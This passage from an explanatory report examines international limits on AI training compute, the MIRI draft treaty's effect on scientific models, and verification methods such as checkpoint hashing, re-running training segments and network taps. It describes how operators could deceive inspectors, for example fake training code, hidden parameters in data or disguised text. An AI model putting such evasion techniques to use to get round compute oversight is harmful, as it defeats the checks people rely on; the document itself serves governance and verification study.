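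Executive Order 14110 came a little closer to what an inspector would need. Besides reports on models, it required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, about 300 times the peak speed of the example cluster of 1,000 A100s. The government could have learned from these reports where large training runs were possible, but not what the chips were doing.

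The most important gap concerns models outside the rules. In Europe, a weather service that trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP does not have to report it. This spares honest scientists some work, but an inspector under an agreement would want to ask about such a run. Erben and colleagues treat checking a declared amount of computation and detecting undeclared runs as separate problems. An agreement would have to address both, so operators would need to declare large scientific runs even when the limit did not apply to them. If the declaration threshold were 10²³ FLOP, few weather or materials laboratories would have to file a declaration, but several of the protein and genome developers would.

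States would also have more trouble with vague definitions. The Commission can judge "significant generality" case by case because the Court of Justice can settle disputes. The Commission also expects the standard for the most advanced models to rise as models improve. Two rival governments might not accept a common court, and each would have an interest in calling its own models narrow and the other's general. The data test for ordinary language and code would misclassify some models, but inspectors from both sides would be more likely to reach the same answer using it.

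## A draft agreement that limits training but encourages applied science

Limits on training itself exist only in proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Several of its articles directly affect science. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and advocate a halt, possibly for decades, to progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). They think building it too early could cause human extinction. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will is missing. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

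### Weather networks and supercomputers under the definitions

Article II defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters by a learning method. It defines AI to include any system that performs tasks requiring learning. Training a neural network on past weather therefore counts as a training run, even if the network can only forecast. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and want to refine it to exclude obviously safe systems such as spellcheck. They keep it broad because a ban on machine learning alone might push developers towards methods that don't technically count as machine learning.

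The training limits don't apply to simulation, which doesn't optimise parameters, but the hardware rules do. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of connected AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example. The inspector's 1,000 A100s have the same peak speed as about 315 H100s, or about 20 times the limit.

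Under Article V, states would have 120 days to place all such clusters in declared, monitored facilities. A large computing centre could stay where it is, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips into a bigger data centre and use them remotely. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that 16 H100s is about what a well-funded university laboratory has. Some academic groups would therefore come under the treaty even if they never trained an AI model.

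The counting rule could also affect scientists. Under the draft, a training run's total is the number of operations it performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. If the conversion is proportional to the number of bits, as it is in the draft's measure of chip speed, training a physics model in 32-bit arithmetic would count as twice the operations performed.

### Approval above 10²² FLOP and a ban above 10²⁴

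Article IV sorts training runs by size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, an operator needs no approval and files no report.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the operator must report the run in advance and wait for written approval.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the run is illegal. For further training of an existing model, this limit is 10²³.

The report would go to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's inspectorate. It would have to include all the training code and data, and an estimate of the FLOP. One inspector from the United States and one from China would be at the site, and either could refuse the run or demand changes. Above 10²² FLOP, the operator could use only techniques on an approved list. During training, the inspectorate could ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

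The draft agreement would give inspectors the access they need to check a claim about a domain model. They could read the training files, though they would still have to confirm that the operator used the chips to train on those files. A company such as Basecamp Research, which trained its genome model on a proprietary database, would have to show that database to inspectors from both countries. The draft requires access to be logged and supervised, and it forbids inspectors from taking data away. An operator who refuses access can lose permission for the run.

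Paragraph 4 allows carve-outs for medical technology, driverless cars, model safety tests and anything else that the Director-General, who heads the inspectorate, considers safe. A carve-out can permit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision and create a presumption of approval for runs between the two limits. Weather, materials and physics are not on the list, so they would qualify only if the Director-General considered them safe. The developers of a genome model that identifies harmful mutations could perhaps call it medical technology.

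### Chip checks and what happens when they fail

Article VII lists ways to check how operators use their chips, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips, declarations of each job, and re-running declared work to see whether it gives the declared result. The inspectorate could also limit the chips' speed, the bandwidth between them, or which number formats they use.

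The bandwidth limit is meant to allow inference while preventing training, which needs much faster connections. But weather simulations need fast connections too. A supercomputer slowed enough to prevent training might be useless for forecasting, so inspectors would probably have to leave its network unrestricted and rely on other checks. The draft lets them treat clusters differently, depending on how likely each is to be used for AI and how sensitive its work is for national security.

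If the inspectorate cannot get enough assurance that chips are doing permitted work, the operator has to switch them off. American export officials could block the sale of a supercomputer when they had doubts, and this rule gives inspectors a similar power over chips that the operator already owns. An honest laboratory, such as a physics institute with unusual programs, could lose the use of its computer because nobody had worked out how to verify what it runs.

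### Science that the treaty encourages

Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. It describes application-specific AI research, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as "permitted and encouraged", provided the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities.

This condition concerns what the research leads to, so a scientific purpose alone would not satisfy it. GraphCast would pass easily, but Intern-S1 would probably fail because Shanghai AI Laboratory presents the model partly as a step towards general AI.

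The agreement seems to let biologists do their research but require permission for a large training run. A genome laboratory might argue that Article VIII frees it from the limits in Article IV, because Article VIII says that the agreement restricts "only" dangerous research. But Article IV bans any run above its limit, and its carve-outs mention medical technology, which overlaps with the medical diagnostics that Article VIII encourages. That carve-out would be largely unnecessary if Article VIII already exempted such work.

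The agreement could also restrict research on methods. The Arc Institute compared more than 300 small models before choosing a design for its first DNA model. If a laboratory found a design that needed far less computation to learn from long DNA sequences, the same design might also reduce the computation needed to train language models. Article VIII restricts methods that would dramatically reduce the computation needed for general-purpose systems on the way to superintelligence. The inspectorate could then classify the design as controlled, which would mean monitoring and review, or as prohibited. If the design were prohibited, nobody could publish or teach research on it, so the biologists might be unable to explain how their model works, even if they could still study genomes.

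### The limits applied to scientific models

The table applies the draft to models from the earlier sections, as if their developers had started training after it took effect.

| Model | Training FLOP | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast (weather) | about 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| ORBIT, largest version (climate) | about 5 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| WeatherNext 3, each copy (weather) | 0.2–1.4 × 10²³ | Approval needed |
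| ESMC (proteins) | 2.4 × 10²³ | Approval needed |
| Intern-S1, training added to Qwen3 | 8.4 × 10²³ | Over the 10²³ limit for existing models |
| ESM3 (proteins) | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Illegal without a carve-out |
| Evo 2 (genomes) | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | Illegal without a carve-out |

Training GraphCast took a tenth of the computation that the first limit allows. The 32 chips that trained it have a combined peak speed equal to only about nine H100s, so a laboratory could repeat the work outside any monitored facility if the chips also stayed within the memory limit. But an inspector who assumed that the chips ran at peak speed for the whole four weeks would calculate 2.1 × 10²² FLOP and conclude that the run had needed approval. A laboratory near the limit would be wise to record how many operations it uses.

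ORBIT's training would need no approval either, but the supercomputer it ran on would still be under constant monitoring.

ESM3's training compute exceeds the ban's threshold by only 7%. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, could have complied by training it slightly less, and the model would probably have been almost as good. Counting only the first pass through the data would also make the run look legal, at 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

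To stay below 10²⁴ FLOP, the Arc Institute would have had to train Evo 2 on about 4.1 trillion DNA letters instead of 9.3 trillion, or train a smaller model. Biologists could continue to use Evo 2 because it already exists. The 10²³ FLOP limit for existing models would also let them train it further, with approval, on up to about 410 billion letters at a time.

The draft applies that limit to each run and does not specify how to add up several runs on the same model. An operator might therefore try to build a large model in steps, although inspectors would have to approve every step above 10²² FLOP and could refuse if they recognised the pattern. European law also counts the computation from earlier runs.

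### Who decides, and who has to prove what

The inspectorate grants carve-outs, and its Director-General judges whether an activity is safe. An Executive Council appoints and can recall the Director-General, and oversees the budget. At first the Council's only members would be the United States and China, and either could veto any carve-out. A Swiss institute that wanted to train a larger genome model would need both governments to accept the carve-out, and Switzerland would have no vote. Switzerland could raise a dispute, but the Council would hear it.

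Before training, the applicant must reveal its code and data and persuade the Director-General that the work is safe. The Director-General has no deadline for answering. The Director-General can also tighten the limits at once if waiting would be a security risk, and the change lasts 30 days unless the Council approves it for longer. Such a change could make a training run illegal after a laboratory had spent months planning it.

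A claim of scientific purpose would be nearly worthless after an unauthorised run. Article II states that unauthorised AI development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An unapproved copy of Evo 2 would fall under this presumption even if every file contained DNA. The MIRI draft describes no way to rebut the presumption, whereas a provider can contest the one in European law.

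The presumption matters because Article XII allows states to act against development aimed at superintelligence, normally starting with sanctions but with sabotage or military force as a last resort. Any action would have to be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out an attack on a genome laboratory. Still, the laboratory would fall into the same legal category as a secret superintelligence project. The presumption would also help inspectors, who would only need to show the size of the run and the lack of permission. They would not have to prove what the operator intended, which American officials had to guess at with the Russian weapons laboratories.

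The inspectorate could ease some of this burden by presuming approval for any model trained on almost no ordinary language or computer code. A protein laboratory would then only have to show what its data were, instead of arguing from first principles that its project was safe.

### The cost to science

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that broad limits give up benefits as well as reducing risks, which is why most such proposals plan for the limits to end eventually. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities. Their main reply is that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify that loss. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks the risk is much smaller or that a genome model adds nothing to it.

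Under the draft agreement, operators could keep running existing models, and the great majority of the scientific models in the earlier sections are below 10²² FLOP or could have been trained with approval. The training ban would mainly affect a few protein and genome projects, and it isn't clear how much those gain from their size. Evo 2's developers report that its 20-billion-parameter version matches the larger one.

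The agreement would hinder biologists more if the inspectorate had to keep lowering the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the inspectorate would have to lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP within two years to cover equally capable language models. ESMC would then be over the limit, although protein models would be no more dangerous than before. The restrictions on research are meant to slow the fall in the computation needed, so the effect on biologists depends partly on how well those restrictions work.

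Scher and colleagues hope that the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, which seems too optimistic for simulation. Article VIII restricts the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, and physicists increasingly run their simulations on the same chips. Weather services might have to use the present generation of chips for decades, even if they never trained a model. A carve-out in Article IV would not help, because that article covers training, not chip design.

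Finke proposes raising the limit in steps to address its long-term drawbacks. States would first agree on a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the rules. Raising the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP would allow Evo 2 without anyone having to decide whether it was science. The MIRI draft has no end date, but the inspectorate could propose a higher limit at any time, and the Council would review the whole agreement every three years.

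### Vetoes and loopholes

Because China and the United States each hold a veto, either could block the other's cancer model to gain leverage in a trade dispute. Foreign policy has overridden technical rules before, as in the 1976 sale of an American computer to China. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement has to satisfy both countries because they lead in AI, and that a small group of decision-makers can react faster. That explains why the two governments would want a veto over the limits, but not why each laboratory should depend on it. The draft allows the Council to delegate routine scientific approvals to the inspectorate, but either member could still overrule a decision.

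A company could also use a carve-out as a loophole by applying to train a language model for drug discovery and then using it for everything else. Finke similarly argues that companies with money at stake would try to meet the conditions for lifting a limit, whether or not doing so served the conditions' purpose. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would see the data first and could test the model during training, so deceiving them would be much harder than it was to mislead an export official with a statement of purpose. Whether a company succeeded would depend on how the inspectorate worded the carve-out. A chatbot trained on chemistry papers could qualify under "drug discovery" but not under "models trained only on molecular structures".

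Another gap is that small training runs don't have to be reported. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power, or around 10²¹ FLOP. GraphCast's training used about the same amount. A group could therefore test ideas for better language models without reporting it, while claiming to do weather research.

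Scher lists 28 ways to enforce limits on research, including resident auditors, advance review of research plans, automated checks of code, and tests for unexplained gains in a model's abilities. Some would apply to organisations whose legitimate work resembles restricted research, and these could include a genome laboratory that designs its own networks. The paper does not settle which research to restrict, so a scientist could not yet know in advance whether a new training method was an encouraged application or a violation.

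The rules could also put people who obey them at a disadvantage. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites and power records can usually reveal undeclared sites with around 10,000 H100s, but that detection gets much worse below this size. A site with 1,000 needs cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. The draft relies on whistleblowers, sales records and short-notice inspections to find such places. If these failed, a hidden laboratory could train Evo 2 even though the rules would prevent a declared one from doing so.

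### Higher and lower limits in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four of the eight set numerical thresholds. The MIRI draft has the lowest threshold for a ban, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, while Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would require a licence above 10²⁵ and ban training above 10²⁷. The comparison also covers enforcement, but not exceptions for specialised AI, so it shows only how large a scientific model could become before it needed an exception.

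*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), an older review, describes a different proposal by Bilge, under which only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Proposal | Oversight begins | Ban begins | A run the size of Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ | Needs a carve-out |
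| Bilge | 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Only in the joint laboratory |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not given | 10²⁵ | Below the ban |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | Below both limits |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | Below both limits |

Bilge's rule would allow the research, but the biologists might have to hand their project to an institution set up mainly for AI safety.

Some of the proposals also limit speed. Miotti and colleagues would ban anything above 10¹⁹ operations per second. Argonne's Aurora supercomputer can theoretically do about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ in 16-bit arithmetic. If the limit applied to whole machines, Aurora would exceed it even if it ran only simulations. This proposal might therefore need an exception for scientific hardware more than for scientific models.

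Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty without a fixed ban. AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The proposal is about advanced general-purpose AI, so a weather model should fall outside its intended scope, though a compute threshold alone wouldn't exclude it. Audits would suit narrow models fairly well. A weather model that cannot write code would not help with a cyberattack, but a genome model would need a more careful biological test.

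High limits affect few scientists, because almost none of them reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but they also allow more frontier training. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a ban at 10²⁷ would not have stopped them, although the licensing rule at 10²⁵ may well have covered them. A ban at 10²⁴ would have stopped any that used more than that, along with ESM3 and Evo 2. As frontier developers need less computation for the same abilities, states that want an effective limit will have to lower it further into the range that biologists use, and the outcome will depend more on how they write the exemptions.

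## Training records and re-running as proof of a declared purpose

Whatever definition of science an agreement used, inspectors would need evidence that an operator's chips did what the operator declared. The most direct evidence comes from re-running part of the declared computation and comparing the results. Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so researchers have looked for ways to get enough evidence from re-running small samples of it.

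### Shavit's scheme

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system that countries that do not trust each other could use to check each other's training runs. The system adapts proof-of-learning, an earlier method that lets developers prove they trained a model themselves.

The system relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from files. Changing one bit of a file changes its hash completely, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. An operator can therefore hand over a file's hash today, keep the file secret, and later prove that the file has not changed.

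The scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, low-level software on each AI chip copies the model parameters in the chip's memory to the operator's storage and records a hash of the copy. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy contains only part of it.
2. The operator keeps a training record for every run. It contains the code settings, the training data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved at intervals. At first the inspector gets only hashes of these files.
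3. The inspector picks chips at random from a register of all AI chips, looks for signs of tampering, and collects the hashes that the chips recorded.
4. For each hash, the operator has to identify the training record that produced those parameters.
5. The two sides re-run randomly chosen segments of that record on a cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection. They start from one checkpoint, train on the recorded data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.
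6. If the results agree, software on the same cluster checks whether the run followed the rules. It can also test the finished model.

The fourth and fifth steps make this useful for checking a claim of scientific purpose. A model's parameters depend on the data it learned from, so training on proteins should not reproduce parameters that came from training on English. The hashes connect those parameters to particular chips, which job logs or a folder of protein sequences could not do by themselves.

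The results may not match exactly, because chips may add numbers in a different order each time and round them differently, so the inspector has to allow a small difference between the two checkpoints.

Shavit also calculated how many chips an inspector would have to examine. If an operator had 100,000 H100-class chips, examining about 770 a year would give a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. For a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the number rises to about 24,000, nearly a quarter of the total. These figures assume that the operator uses the chips with perfect efficiency, which makes a run harder to catch, but inspection would probably still be expensive if the limit were as low as the compute used to train today's larger protein models.

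Simulation is a bigger problem for this scheme. Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing other work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt from recording parameters. The guarantee would then cover only the remaining chips, and a dishonest operator would train on the exempt ones. The power and telemetry studies of 2026 make an exemption less risky, because an inspector could watch the exempt chips for signs of training.

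The scheme also needs a reliable way to recognise a false training record, which Shavit left as an open problem. For example, an operator could report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the parameters that the previous one ended with. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random numbers that the inspector can regenerate. That rule would need an exception for biologists who fine-tune a public model, since they start from a file that someone else made. The inspector could download the same file and compare hashes.

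### Tying a model to its training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the problem of false records. Its goal is "proof-of-training-data", a procedure a developer can use to convince an inspector that particular data produced a particular model.

In their first tool, the operator calculates a hash of the whole dataset, which determines both the model's random starting parameters and the order in which it sees the examples. Changing one amino acid in one protein would give a completely different order. This prevents a known trick, in which a cheat trains a forbidden model first and then designs innocent-looking data that would lead to the same parameters. To design such data, the cheat needs to know what the parameters will be when the model reaches each example, but any change to the data also changes the order and the starting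 parameters.

The second tool relies on memorisation. A model does slightly better on examples it has just seen than on similar ones it has never seen:

memorisation = average error on unseen examples − error on this example

If a protein model's error averages 2.5 bits per amino acid on unseen proteins and is 2.4 on a protein from the latest training segment, that protein's score is 0.1. An example's score tends to jump right after the model trains on it and then fade. An inspector can therefore check whether each checkpoint shows this jump for the data that supposedly came just before it. This only requires running the model, which takes much less computation than repeating the training.

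Choi and colleagues tried both tools mainly on a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also staged several kinds of cheating:

- They joined the first half of one run to the second half of another. The parameters jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the data from before it.
- They invented intermediate checkpoints by averaging two real ones. These lacked the usual memory of the latest data.
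- They left out some of the declared data. The memorisation scores gave a good estimate of the largest share that could be missing.
- They added undeclared data to one segment. The memorisation test missed this, because an inspector cannot test examples that nobody has disclosed. But the parameters moved further than usual in that segment, and re-running it gave a different result.

Undeclared additions matter most for a scientific claim, because an operator could mix English text into a run declared as protein training. In the experiment, re-running a segment exposed an addition of just 5% computer code. Choi and colleagues warn that modest additions to a few segments could go undetected. But a language model needs an enormous amount of text, so the operator would have to falsify a large share of the segments, which makes random checks effective.

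The new tests use as little as 1.3% of the original training computation, not counting any re-running. But the experiments covered only language models. Protein models often go through the same data several times, and Choi and colleagues say that the memorisation tests may need adjusting for models trained with many passes over less data. An experiment with two passes still showed the effect. The tools do not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own data during training, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance.

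### Declared and undeclared work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025) separates checking that the declared work is genuine from checking that the operator did nothing else. Re-running can do only the first. For the second, the inspector has to compare the declared work with the total chip time, or use other evidence such as network records, interviews and whistleblowers.

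Baker and colleagues also suggest a way to check simulations. A physics program can save the state of the simulated system at intervals, and the inspector can re-run the segment between two saved states. A weather service could then prove what its chips did instead of asking for an exemption. The segments would have to be short, because tiny rounding differences grow quickly in a simulated atmosphere. If a laboratory screened a million possible drugs, the inspector could repeat the analysis for a random sample of them.

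Re-running is reliable only if the training program is genuine. Baker and colleagues describe fake training code that would reproduce every checkpoint without training anything, by loading parameters calculated earlier and hidden in the "data". They suggest requiring the code to have separate parts for calculating the error, finding the direction in which to change each parameter, and making the change. The inspector could then replace the second part with a trusted version and check whether the result stays the same.

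Comparing declared work with chip time causes trouble for honest scientists. Baker and colleagues consider having inspectors assume that operators run their programs efficiently, so that nobody can use a slow program to hide a second job. GraphCast ran at about 5% of its chips' peak speed, so its developers would have failed such a test. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors help operators speed up their code, but a laboratory may not want to rewrite a working program to make inspection easier.

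*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is more definite about timing. It concludes that states cannot yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes would need special checking hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

### What researchers have built

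Much of the work since then concerns network taps, devices that record what passes through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device to hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The inspector gets only the hashes, while the operator stores the data and must produce any item the inspector later asks for. Optical splitters let each side watch what the other receives, so they don't need a processor that both trust.

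The device would not stop an operator from secretly training a model, but it should make it hard to get the model out unnoticed. Cankaya and colleagues designed it for data centres that serve chatbots. A scientific centre may be harder to check because its data can be much larger than a model. A model with 20 billion parameters takes up 40 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which is less than 0.3% of the 15 terabytes in the Well, the physics collection used to train Walrus. An operator might hide the model in the last digits of simulation results, and the inspector would have to re-run some of those simulations to check the digits.

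This device is still a design, but companies have tested some components. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* compares ways to hash traffic on different hardware. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports that Amodo Design and another company, Ulyssean, have also built prototype physical taps.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how such parts could fit together. Taps would collect the evidence, and inspectors would later examine random samples on machines with no outside connection. Keeping the simple devices that make and compare hashes separate from the powerful chips that re-run the work would leave less equipment to secure against tampering.

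Researchers have also made re-running more practical. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the directions in which training moves the parameters, and allows small numerical differences because exact repetition is difficult in software written for speed. Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace re-running, but they still require too much computation for routine training of large models.

*SciCheck* (2026) reduces the number of checkpoints a scientist must store. After each pass through the data, the scientist publishes a single hash covering all the checkpoints from that pass. A random number generated after the hash is published determines which segments will be checked. The scientist keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest.

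### A worked audit of a protein model

Suppose an institute declares that it trained a protein model with 20 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. (The institute is fictional.) The usual formula gives 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The institute used 1,024 H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, training should have taken 6.9 days:

2.4 × 10²³ ÷ (1,024 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 592,000 seconds

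But the logs show 21 days of equally heavy use. At the same utilisation, the chips could have done about 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which leaves around 5 × 10²³ FLOP unexplained. That is enough to train a language model of the same size on 4.1 trillion tokens of text.

The inspector should first time the institute's program on a few H100s. If it runs at only 13% of peak speed, the declared model accounts for all 21 days. Suppose it runs at 40%. The institute then says that its first attempt failed and that it trained many small models to find good settings. It produces these records:

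| Job | FLOP | Time on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Declared model | 2.4 × 10²³ | 6.9 days |
| First attempt, abandoned after 1.5 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²³ | 5.1 days |
| 60 trial models with 1 billion parameters, 350 billion tokens each | 1.3 × 10²³ | 3.6 days |
| No record | 1.9 × 10²³ | 5.4 days |

These explanations are plausible, but an abandoned run is also a convenient cover story because nobody expects a finished model from it. The institute could copy three-quarters of the checkpoints from the successful run and present them as the abandoned run. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for such near-duplicates. Two genuine runs with different random starting points would have very different parameters, even with the same data.

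The inspector would also want documents from every stage of the project. Each of them supports a different part of the claim:

| Document | What it would prove if genuine | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Research plan and allocation record | The institute planned this project and received chip time for it | What the chips did with that time |
| Job logs | Which chips ran which job, and when | Whether a job's name matches its content |
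| Data source and fingerprints (hashes) | Where the protein data came from, and that they have not changed since the institute recorded the hashes | Whether the chips trained on them |
| Code | What the program does and how fast it runs | Whether the institute ran it on this data |
| Checkpoints | With the data and code, that training on proteins leads from one saved model to the next | What other jobs the chips did |
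| Finished model | What the model can do | When and where someone trained it |
| Scientific output | That researchers obtained results with a protein model | Whether they needed this model or this much computation |

The dates of records matter as much as their contents. An allocation record is more convincing if a funding agency has held a copy since before the run, because the institute could quickly write a research plan afterwards. Hashes should likewise reach the inspector during training. Scientific output is the weakest evidence for the amount of computation, because a small or downloaded model might have produced it.

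### How many segments to check

If 5% of the segments in the declared run are false and the inspector re-runs 60 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about 95%, because the chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. This assumes that re-running always exposes a false segment and that the institute cannot predict which segments the inspector will choose.

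The inspector needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment if 1% of segments are false, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are. Cankaya and colleagues similarly calculate that 3,200 checks would detect misreporting of 0.1% with 96% probability. The number of checks does not depend on the length of the run, which makes sampling attractive for large runs.

The computation needed to re-run segments depends on their length. If the institute saved 10,000 checkpoints, each segment would cover 200 million tokens. Re-running 60 of them would take 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.6% of the original computation. A trusted cluster of 64 H100s could finish in about 16 hours.

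Shorter segments need more storage. A full checkpoint contains every parameter, plus two running averages per parameter, which the training program uses to choose its next step. At 32 bits per number, each checkpoint takes 240 gigabytes, so 10,000 would fill 2.4 petabytes. *SciCheck*'s approach would reduce the storage needed. If the dataset held 800 billion amino acids and the model went through it two and a half times, the institute would need to store at most about 4,000 checkpoints at once, plus the few selected for checking.

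Sampling can miss a single join between two unrelated runs. If one segment in 10,000 is false, 60 checks have a 0.6% chance of finding it. The inspector should therefore apply the low-compute tests from Choi and colleagues to every segment, and re-run only the random sample and any segments that look suspicious.

Even if the declared run passes every check, the other 5.4 days remain unexplained, because the inspector can sample only from records that the institute has handed over. The hashes in Shavit's scheme would help. If each chip recorded a hash every ten days on average, the 1,024 chips would have produced around 550 in those 5.4 days. An inspector who examined 20 of the chips could expect to find about 11 of these hashes, and each should match a training record. If none did, the institute would struggle to explain this as the loss of a few logs.

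### Testing the finished model for language ability

The 20 standard amino acids are written with every letter of the English alphabet except B, J, O, U, X and Z. An inspector could therefore give the protein model English sentences with those six letters left out and measure how well it predicts the next letter or a hidden one. A model trained only on proteins should do badly. If the institute's model did well, that would mean the institute had trained it on text at some point or started from a model already trained on text.

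Bad results on an English test are weaker evidence, because the institute could have disguised English as proteins, much as an operator could disguise it as DNA. The model would then fail a test in ordinary spelling. Besides searching the training data for coded text, the inspector could briefly fine-tune both the institute's model and a new protein model of the same design on English. If the institute's model learns much faster, it may have hidden language ability.

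The institute could also submit someone else's protein model, but re-running the last few segments can show whether the submitted model came from the declared run. Some earlier checkpoints are worth testing too, in case the institute first trained a language model and then overwrote its abilities with protein data.

None of this would show what the chips did during the 5.4 days. The missing 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP is too little to train a frontier model from scratch, but the institute could have used it to continue training an existing one. A single such run would exceed the MIRI draft's limit for existing models.

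Baker and colleagues list increasingly forceful responses to inconclusive evidence like this. The inspector could first ask for clarification, then interview the engineers or take more samples. Next, the two sides could agree to let people read the institute's code and data directly. In extreme cases, the inspector could demand that the institute switch off its chips during the investigation. For five missing days at a protein institute, questions and interviews seem proportionate, unless a chip's hash matches none of the institute's records.

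### Patient data, unpublished results and trade secrets

Re-running the training requires the original data, and scientists often have good reasons not to hand them over. Human genomes, for example, can identify patients and their relatives. A hospital might also require the institute to delete its copy of the data when the project ends, and the inspector would then be unable to re-run the training.

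Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk of storing sensitive data. The data could stay encrypted in the country they came from, or large data owners could keep them and produce them on request. The rules could also require storage for only a short time, perhaps days, if the inspector finds nothing wrong. Alternatively, the inspector could choose a random sample from the hashes, and the operator would then store only that sample. This suits a hospital better than keeping every genome, but the inspector must choose before the deletion date.

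Unpublished results are easier to protect, because they usually need to stay secret only until publication. A hash proves that a laboratory had a result on a certain date without revealing the result, which might also help scientists in a dispute over who made a discovery first. The inspector could wait until after publication to open the file, unless doubts about the chip use made it urgent to look sooner.

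Trade secrets, such as the private database behind the genome model EDEN, need protection for longer. In Shavit's scheme, a company would load its data onto the trusted cluster, where agreed software would perform the checks and report only whether the run passed. The cluster could be on the company's premises, so the data would not have to leave the site.

Reporting only a pass or fail would protect the company well, but it would make mistakes hard to investigate. If a model failed because it was unusual, even though the company had declared it honestly, someone would probably have to look at the data to find out why. The company might accept a few inspectors in a supervised room with no phones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspection can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspection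 works only if the company trusts the inspectors to keep quiet about what they saw, and a government may not trust inspectors from a rival state to do so.

Building the trusted cluster is also difficult. Choi and colleagues point out that the inspector needs hardware that can approximately reproduce the original training, which could be a problem if a laboratory uses rare or very expensive machines. They suggest that the operator could re-run a segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints closer together. The inspector would choose one of the resulting shorter segments for the operator to re-run in the same way, until a segment was small enough to check elsewhere.

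### Limits on traffic between groups of chips

States could avoid some of this checking with bandwidth limits like those in the MIRI draft. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Users' questions and a finished model's answers are small enough to pass over the slow connections. But the groups could not easily train one model together, because they would have to keep exchanging gradients, which contain a number for every parameter.

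Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a simple version on two servers with two A100s each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers. Answering text questions used around 10 kilobytes a second, and generating images peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. They proposed a limit of one megabyte a second.

They also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which the servers work separately and combine their results only occasionally. Exchanging results once every 500 steps cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the exchanges because they reached 150 to 200 megabytes a second. However, the monitor was ordinary software on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say its readings would be trivial to fake.

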